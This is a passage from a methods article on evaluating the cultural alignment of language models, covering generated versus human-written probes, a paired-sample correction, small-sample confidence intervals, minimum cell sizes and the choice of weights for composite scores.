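Gill and colleagues found support for this doubt in reading comprehension rather than culture. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two tests, rejected invalid questions and kept only those on which at least two of three people gave the same answer. On DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers, all five models they tried still scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated version than on the human-written one. The human-written sample may have been unusually hard, since one of the models, o3-mini, scored 74 on it and 84 on another sample from DROP.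 Even compared with that other sample, o3-mini scored 7 points higher on the generated version.

On the other test, about negation, the gaps ranged from less than one point to 14. GPT-4o moved from last to first among the five models. Small samples may explain part of that change, but it shows that easier probes can raise models' scores by different amounts.

A model can also have an advantage on probes it wrote itself. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language for all three to translate. In the four translation directions into English, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other two models' texts, even when an independent program did the scoring. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26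 and 0.55 places.

The advantage was strongest in languages with little training text, where each model relied on a narrow set of patterns. Choosing more varied texts only partly reduced it. For cultural tests, Xu and colleagues' results suggest using a generator that isn't among the tested models, or at least using several generators and reporting scores separately for each.

#### Stereotyped and Western-leaning material

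There is less direct evidence about stereotypes in generated probes, so we have to rely on studies of simulated survey answers. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked Gemma-4-31B, an open model, to answer survey questions as a typical human. Its answers fell among those of Catholic Europe on Inglehart and Welzel's map. Naming a country moved the answers toward that country's, but not far enough. The answers also varied much less than those of real respondents.

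Abels and colleagues then gave twelve models short descriptions based on what individual respondents in each country had said about their values. This reduced the error in most cases, most of all for countries such as Ghana that have little presence in training text. The result supports the advice to supply the generator with outside material. However, the method needs survey answers from the target population, so it can't help with a culture that hasn't been surveyed.

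More detail in a prompt doesn't always help. Chae and colleagues found that country labels alone exaggerated the differences between countries, while detailed invented biographies shrank them. They drew the biographies' attributes from the same list for every country, which may explain some of the shrinkage. Yet answers generated with the biographies were closest to real answers on the usual distance measure in six of eight comparisons. A builder who checks generated material only against each country's data could therefore choose a method that makes countries look more alike than they are.

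These distortions directly affect a cultural alignment score that uses generated answers as its reference. If people supply the reference answers and the model generates only the questions, the distortions matter only as far as they affect the topics of those questions. None of the simulation studies measures that effect.

CAReDiO is designed to avoid both blandness and caricature. Starting from a list of questions, a model writes several answers for the target culture. The method scores each answer separately on how strongly it is associated with that culture and how much it differs from answers for other cultures. The model then rewrites the question to favour the best answer, and the cycle repeats. Yao and colleagues used this method to make a dataset for 15 cultures, which native annotators rated above the comparison datasets for accuracy and the importance of its content.

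GPT-4.1 extracted about 2,027 distinct cultural points per culture from this dataset, compared with 1,521 from a collection of manually curated datasets. But the generated samples are about twelve times as long, so the larger number is not surprising. The dataset is also the second most repetitive of the six Yao and colleagues compared, by one measure of similarity.

CAReDiO produces training data, and using its method to build a test would raise two problems. The method scores how representative an answer is by polling 21 simulated people, experts and researchers, all played by a language model, so the circularity returns. It also favours material that distinguishes a culture from its neighbours. Much of life in region D may resemble life in region C, so a probe set that leaves out what they share wouldn't represent D.

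#### Evidence that generated material can be good

Some studies are more encouraging. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), human judges found no stereotypes in 80 to 100% of a model's statements about weddings and death in Egypt, Indonesia, Japan and China. Most tests, however, cover these countries far better than their thinnest cells. *CultureScope* (2025) built 44,100 cultural questions automatically, and human experts rated them highly. But the experts checked facts and logic rather than difficulty, so some of the questions may be easy.

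*From Model to Classroom* (2025) compared generated and human-written reading questions for Portuguese schoolchildren and found them about equally difficult and equally good at separating strong from weak pupils. Generated probes are therefore not always easier than human-written ones. But a reading passage supplies the facts for its questions, whereas a generator writing a cultural probe must already know them. Some of the generated questions were also in Brazilian Portuguese, which has more training text than European Portuguese, a milder form of the problem in region D.

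Together, these results suggest that reviewers can remove most wrong or offensive drafts but can't fill gaps in the topics the generator covers. Finding those gaps requires questions that local people have written without the model's help.

### Correcting with a small human-written sample

A builder can ask people from region D to write some probes and compare the tested model's average score on these with its average score on the generated ones. The difference estimates the generator's error. But if the two sets are unrelated, subtracting the whole difference from the generated average gives the human-written average, so the generated probes add nothing to the estimate.

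They become useful when the probes come in pairs. The builder draws topics at random from a list that represents the region, and has the generator write a probe on each. For m of the topics, a local person also writes a probe without seeing the generated one. The corrected score for the cell is

λ × ḡ + (1/m) × Σ_j (y_j − λ × g_j),

where ḡ is the average mark on the N generated probes without a human-written partner, y_j is the mark on human-written probe j, g_j is the mark on its generated partner, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the generated probes count. If generated probes are 15 points too easy, they are too easy in both places, and the error cancels for any λ fixed in advance.

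This estimator comes from work on simulated survey respondents. For probes, its variance is

λ² × σ_g²/N + (variance of y − λ × g)/m,

where σ_g² is the variance of a mark on a generated probe. With the best λ, this becomes

(σ_y²/m) × (1 − r² × N/(N + m)),

where σ_y² is the variance of a mark on a human-written probe and r is the correlation between the marks in a pair. If a model that gets the generated probe right usually gets its human-written partner right too, r is high and the generated probes help a lot. If r is zero, they don't help at all.

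In the example, suppose local people write 30 probes about region D and the generator writes 120, 30 of which are each paired with a human-written probe. The generated probes are again 15 points too easy. To keep the arithmetic simple, the last four rows leave out D's original ten probes.

| Probes used for region D | Typical error for D | Typical error of the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Ten original | 0.158 | 0.042 |
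| Ten original and 90 generated, uncorrected | 0.143 | 0.039 |
| 30 human-written | 0.091 | 0.027 |
| 30 human-written and 120 generated, λ = 1, r = 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| The same, best λ (0.39), r = 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| The same, best λ (0.63), r = 0.8 | 0.066 | 0.022 |

Most of the estimate's accuracy comes from the thirty human-written probes, which on their own give a much more accurate estimate than the ninety uncorrected generated ones. Adding the generated probes is like having 37 human-written probes instead of 30 if the correlation is 0.5, and 58 if it is 0.8. Full correction with λ = 1 can make the estimate worse because it adds all the noise of the generated probes. Even with unlimited generated probes, it improves on the human-written sample alone only if the correlation is above about 0.5.

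Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found the same pattern with three questions from American surveys, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They had four small models simulate the respondents using four methods. The estimates were off by 35 to 86% on average, depending on the method. Combining the simulated answers with 100 real ones reduced the average error to 3 to 5%.

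That reduction is only weak evidence that the simulated answers are useful, because the best λ averaged just 0.05 to 0.30, so the corrected estimates came mostly from the 100 people. Adding the simulations improved precision by 1 to 7% on average, but using them at full weight reduced it as much as losing a third or more of the human sample would.

The correction for a cell has to be based on probes from that cell. When Krsteski and colleagues applied a single population-wide correction to seven subgroups, the error fell in six but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% among women. A correction based on probes about region A could likewise increase the error for region D, where the generator probably makes different mistakes.

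A very small sample allows only a limited correction. With ten pairs, ninety further generated probes and a correlation of 0.5, the combined set is about as informative as 13 human-written probes. The builder also has to estimate the correlation to choose λ, and with ten pairs that estimate could easily be off by 0.25 or more. It is safer to fix a low λ beforehand or use the human-written probes alone.

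Ten pairs are also too few to show reliably whether there is an error to correct. Detecting a generator error of 15 points at the usual threshold takes about 40 pairs if the correlation is 0.5, or 17 if it is 0.8. Without pairing, it takes about 80 human-written probes alongside 90 generated ones, and a builder with that many human-written probes has little need for the generator.

None of these studies reports the correlation for cultural probes. Putri and colleagues' dataset could provide a first estimate because people and GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions about the same concepts. However, the correction is limited by who writes the human questions. Eleven of the dataset's twelve writers came from Java and one from Bali, so using their questions to correct generated ones about Indonesia would bring the score closer to what people in Java think worth asking.

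## Reporting scores by cell

Two different models can have the same composite score. The first model in the four-region example scores 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 in regions A to D, which gives 0.650 under equal target shares. A model that scored 0.65 in every region would also get 0.650, but it would serve people in region D better and people in region A worse. Readers can tell the two models apart only if the researcher publishes the score for each cell.

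The table below does this for the original 1,000 probes, assuming that each region's result happens to equal its true score.

| Region | Probes | Target share | Weight per probe | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| B | 300 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| C | 90 | 0.25 | 2.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| D | 10 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
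| Plain composite | 1,000 | | | 0.749 | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| Weighted composite | 1,000 | 1.00 | | 0.650 | 0.57 to 0.73 |

The model clearly does better on A than on C. Region D could be by far the worst or slightly better than B. The weighted composite has a wide interval because D has a count of only 10 but a weight of 25. The ten-point gap between the two composites shows how much the weights matter.

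Readers who disagree with the target shares can also replace them and recompute the overall score without running the model again. With the population shares from earlier, the same four cell scores give 0.640. A cell with no probes should still have a row, with its target share and no score, because otherwise readers will assume that the probes cover every cell.

### Intervals for small counts

The usual interval for an accuracy relies on a normal approximation:

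p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n),

where p̂ is the share of correct answers. For five correct answers out of ten it runs from 0.19 to 0.81.

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, takes the standard error from the possible true scores instead of from the observed one. It contains every true score μ for which

|p̂ − μ| ≤ 1.96 × √(μ × (1 − μ) / n).

Solving for μ, with z = 1.96, gives the two limits:

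[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For five out of ten, these limits are 0.24 and 0.76, so the two methods roughly agree. They disagree badly when all ten answers are right, because the estimated variance is then zero and the normal interval runs from 1 to 1. The Wilson interval runs from 10/(10 + z²), or 0.72, to 1.

A model with a true score of 0.90 gets ten out of ten 35% of the time, and the normal interval then always misses the true score. Overall, the normal interval contains 0.90 only 65% of the time, compared with 93% for the Wilson interval.

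Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the normal interval's coverage is erratic and that textbook rules for when to use it are unreliable. For small samples they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval based on the Jeffreys prior. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the answers, also perform poorly. If all ten answers in a cell are right, for example, every resample will be all right answers, so the interval has zero width.

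The Wilson formula treats the probes as independent. If they share templates, the researcher can replace n with the effective number of probes. When region D's ten probes come from two templates and are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones, the interval widens to 0.13–0.87.

The composite needs the same care. If the model answers all ten of D's probes correctly, the composite is 0.775, and the usual standard error gives an interval of 0.75 to 0.80. A better lower limit uses each cell's Wilson lower limit, l_h:

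composite − √(Σ_h W_h² × (ȳ_h − l_h)²).

This gives 0.70. The upper limit, calculated the same way from the cells' upper limits, stays at 0.80.

### Minimum cell sizes

Some testing programmes withhold the scores of small groups. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American schoolchildren, publishes a group's average only if its sample includes at least 62 students. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs the test, and NCES's *Minimum School and Student Sample Sizes for Reporting Group Results* explains the number. The sample should have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the group and all students, with a design effect of 2. The standard formula gives

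2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63,

which is close to the published figure. The students must also come from at least five of the sampling units that NAEP selects first, because a standard error based on fewer is unreliable. PISA, the international school test, requires 30 students and five schools.

For right-or-wrong probes, half a standard deviation is about 25 percentage points. If the probes are independent, 31 are enough to detect a gap that large, but detecting a gap of ten points takes about 196. The minimum for a cultural test therefore depends on how large a failure its builder wants the table to reveal. It would also be sensible to require several separate templates per cell, much as NAEP requires five sampling units.

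The case for withholding scores is that people remember them without their intervals. If a table lists 0.50 for region D, someone will quote it as a fact about the model, even though ten probes are too few to support it.

But withholding scores removes the groups that the data already cover least. Yavuz and Kaplan report that in some years the results of American Indian and Alaska Native students were missing in more than 40 states. In a cultural test, a minimum of 62 probes would remove region D, where the model does worst. A developer could also avoid publishing a bad score by writing few probes.

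A withheld cell also stays in the composite. According to NCES's *Student Groups*, NAEP's overall results include the students whose group results it withholds. If a cultural test did the same, region D would still have a quarter of the weight and contribute most of the variance, but readers couldn't see why the composite was so uncertain. They could still work out region D's score, since 4 × 0.650 − 0.80 − 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.50.

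One compromise is to publish the score with a warning. NAEP reports did this until 2005, putting an exclamation mark next to estimates with a large coefficient of variation, but NCES dropped the mark after research found it an unreliable indicator. A warning based on the number of probes and templates should work better, because the builder knows both numbers exactly.

A third option is to publish an estimate that also uses other data. Yavuz and Grekov (2026), in *An Appraisal of Small Area Estimation Methods*, drew repeated small samples from the 2019 NAEP results of Black students in four states. Model-based estimates from 43 students were more accurate than plain averages from 62 in about 94% of comparisons, and the models still did better with 20 students. With ten, several were still more accurate, but some had lost their advantage in reliability. The most accurate model used results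 from the previous round of the test, which a new cultural test wouldn't have. Like other shrunk estimates, these should be reported beside the direct score.

For cultural probes, the best default is to publish scores for small cells with a warning. Agencies often suppress results for small groups to protect people's privacy, but this concern doesn't apply to probes. The builder can mark every cell below the minimum and leave it out of any ranking of regions.

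### Why the worst cell is often a thin one

Suppose a model has a true score of 0.70 in each of fifty countries, 45 of which have 100 probes and five of which have only ten. The five thin cells, those with ten probes, are a tenth of the table, but one of them will have the lowest score about two-thirds of the time. More than half the time, at least one of them will score 0.50 or less, which looks like a serious failure. The highest score will usually come from a thin cell too.

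Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, found a similar effect in a study of 4,591 Americans' views on AI. Their statistical models predicted a set of likely answers for each person, which was meant to include the real answer 90% of the time. They compared results for 12 groups defined by race and education, using 100 random divisions of the data. For their strongest model, the best and worst groups were 13.5 points apart in an average division, but only 5.6 points apart when they first averaged each group's results over all 100 divisions. Chance probably explains most of the difference, though Rafe and Das say only that the two figures need not match.

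A researcher who tests every cell against the average has the same problem. With fifty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a cell counts as different only if its p-value (the chance of a gap at least that large if the cell were really average) is below 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but misses many real differences.

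The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the cells reported as different. The researcher sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no larger than its rank times 0.05/k. That cell and all those before it count as different. Suppose ten cells have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018, 0.03 and five values above 0.2. Without a correction, five cells count as different. Bonferroni leaves one and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves four.

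Both corrections make it hard to show that a thin cell is bad. With fifty cells and the Bonferroni correction, the model would have to get at least nine of a country's ten probes wrong before the researcher could say that its true score there was below 0.70. A result of "not significantly different" therefore gives very little information about such a cell. If a thin cell looks bad, it is better to write new probes for it and test the model on those alone. Because the old probes are then used only to choose the cell, the new result needs no correction for the other 49.

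### Sensitivity to the weighting rule

The choice of target can change which model scores higher, so the report should give the result under each reasonable target. The next table does this for the two models in the four-region example. The standard errors assume a correlation of 0.5 between the models' marks within each region.

| Target | First model | Second model | First model's lead | Standard error of lead |
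|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain mean) | 0.749 | 0.750 | −0.001 | 0.013 |
| Expected users | 0.725 | 0.710 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Equal shares per region | 0.650 | 0.580 | 0.070 | 0.041 |
| Population | 0.640 | 0.568 | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Equal shares per cultural cluster | 0.617 | 0.520 | 0.097 | 0.054 |

The first model leads under all four targets, although no lead is much more than two standard errors. The cell scores also give its lead under any other target, which is −0.02 W_A + 0.10 W_C + 0.20 W_D. On these scores, the second model wins only if region A's share exceeds the sum of five times C's share and ten times D's. Readers can judge whether they would want such shares.

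#### A comparison of 59 countries

To check their weighting rule in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) had nine open models from 2023 and 2024 simulate answers to 160 World Values Survey questions for groups of people in 59 countries. A model's accuracy in a country is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its answers and the real ones. Its equality score is the standard deviation of its accuracy across countries divided by the mean, so a lower score means more even performance.

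The questions cover 11 value dimensions of very different sizes. Social values and norms have 42 questions, while religious values have four. The main analysis gives each dimension equal weight, about 9%. Weighting each question equally would give social values and norms 26% of the total weight and religious values 2.5%.

Switching between these rules left the models' rankings on accuracy almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation was only 0.57 for equality, and 0.75 for a composite of the two. Jian and colleagues conclude that their main findings are stable. That is fair for accuracy and for the ranking of countries, which had a correlation of 0.94, but too generous for the ranking of models by equality, since a correlation of 0.57 among nine models is not clearly different from zero. One reason for the low correlation is that four of the nine models had equality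 scores between 0.043 and 0.045, so a tiny change could reorder them. Publishing the scores under both rules would show how close the models are better than a correlation does.

#### Random prompt weights

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) drew 100,000 random sets of prompt weights for each of four general benchmarks. On three of them, a model's score could change by up to 10%. On ANLI, a test of logical inference with 1,200 prompts, the top two models swapped places in about half of the draws. On a news summarisation benchmark, rankings almost never changed.

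Much of this is sampling error. Random weights of this kind make a score vary by about as much as its ordinary standard error, which is 1.4 points for a model with 50% accuracy on 1,200 prompts. The most extreme of 100,000 draws would be about six points above or below the plain mean. The result for ANLI therefore suggests that the top two models were practically tied, and it is little evidence of what would happen under a target that someone might actually choose.

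Ailem and colleagues also tried weights based on clusters of prompts that the models answered similarly, and these moved some models by as many as five places. They point out that no weighting is correct for every use. Their work helped establish that benchmark rankings depend on prompt weights. For cultural tests, however, a few declared targets are more informative than thousands of random ones.

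#### Choices other than the weights

A developer can also get a convenient result by choosing how to ask the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, showed this with an earlier finding, based on forced choices between two options, that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all 11 countries got the same score.

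The neutral answers don't prove that the model has no preferences, because it may have learned to avoid ranking lives when it can. But a researcher who published only one version could support either conclusion, depending on which one they chose. In other experiments, Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

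A table of cells doesn't show choices like these. A researcher who tries four targets, three caps on the weights and two question formats has 24 composites to choose from, and the best of them will look good partly by chance. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design in advance and having others try to overturn the result. For a cultural test, the registration should cover the grid, the target shares, the minimum cell size and the wording of the prompts. The report can still include results from other versions if the researcher labels them as later additions.

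### Whether to publish a composite

The argument against publishing any composite is that it makes a disputed value judgement look like a measurement. Most readers will see the number and skip the target shares, the intervals and the cells. A composite can also reward the wrong thing, and Jian and colleagues' results include an example.

Jian and colleagues' composite combines average error with inequality between countries. It ranks ChatGLM3-6B first and GLM-4-9B second, although GLM-4-9B was more accurate on average (0.739 against 0.675). The published gaps and ratios between each model's best and worst countries imply that GLM-4-9B's lowest country score was also higher, at about 0.66 against 0.61. ChatGLM3-6B ranks first because its results are more even across countries. Jian and colleagues reasonably present the composite only as a supplement to the separate measures.

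However, leaving out the composite doesn't remove the judgement about how much each cell should count. When a ministry has to buy one model, its choice gives some cells more weight than others, unless that model is at least as good as its rivals in every cell. Without a composite, readers will probably average the rows themselves, which weights every cell equally whether or not they intend it. They may also look only at the region they know best.

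Some users can decide without a composite score. A buyer might require a score of at least 0.60 in every region and then choose the cheapest model that qualifies. This rule is unreliable when a cell has few probes. A model with a true score of 0.70 in region D would still fail about 15% of the time, by getting five or fewer of the region's ten probes right.

These users need a composite score, so publishing one is justified if the table of cells appears with it. The score's name should state the target, for example "accuracy with equal regional shares", so that readers can still see how the regions were weighted when someone quotes the number alone. If two models' composites are too close to tell apart, the report should call them tied and let users choose by the scores for the regions that matter to them.
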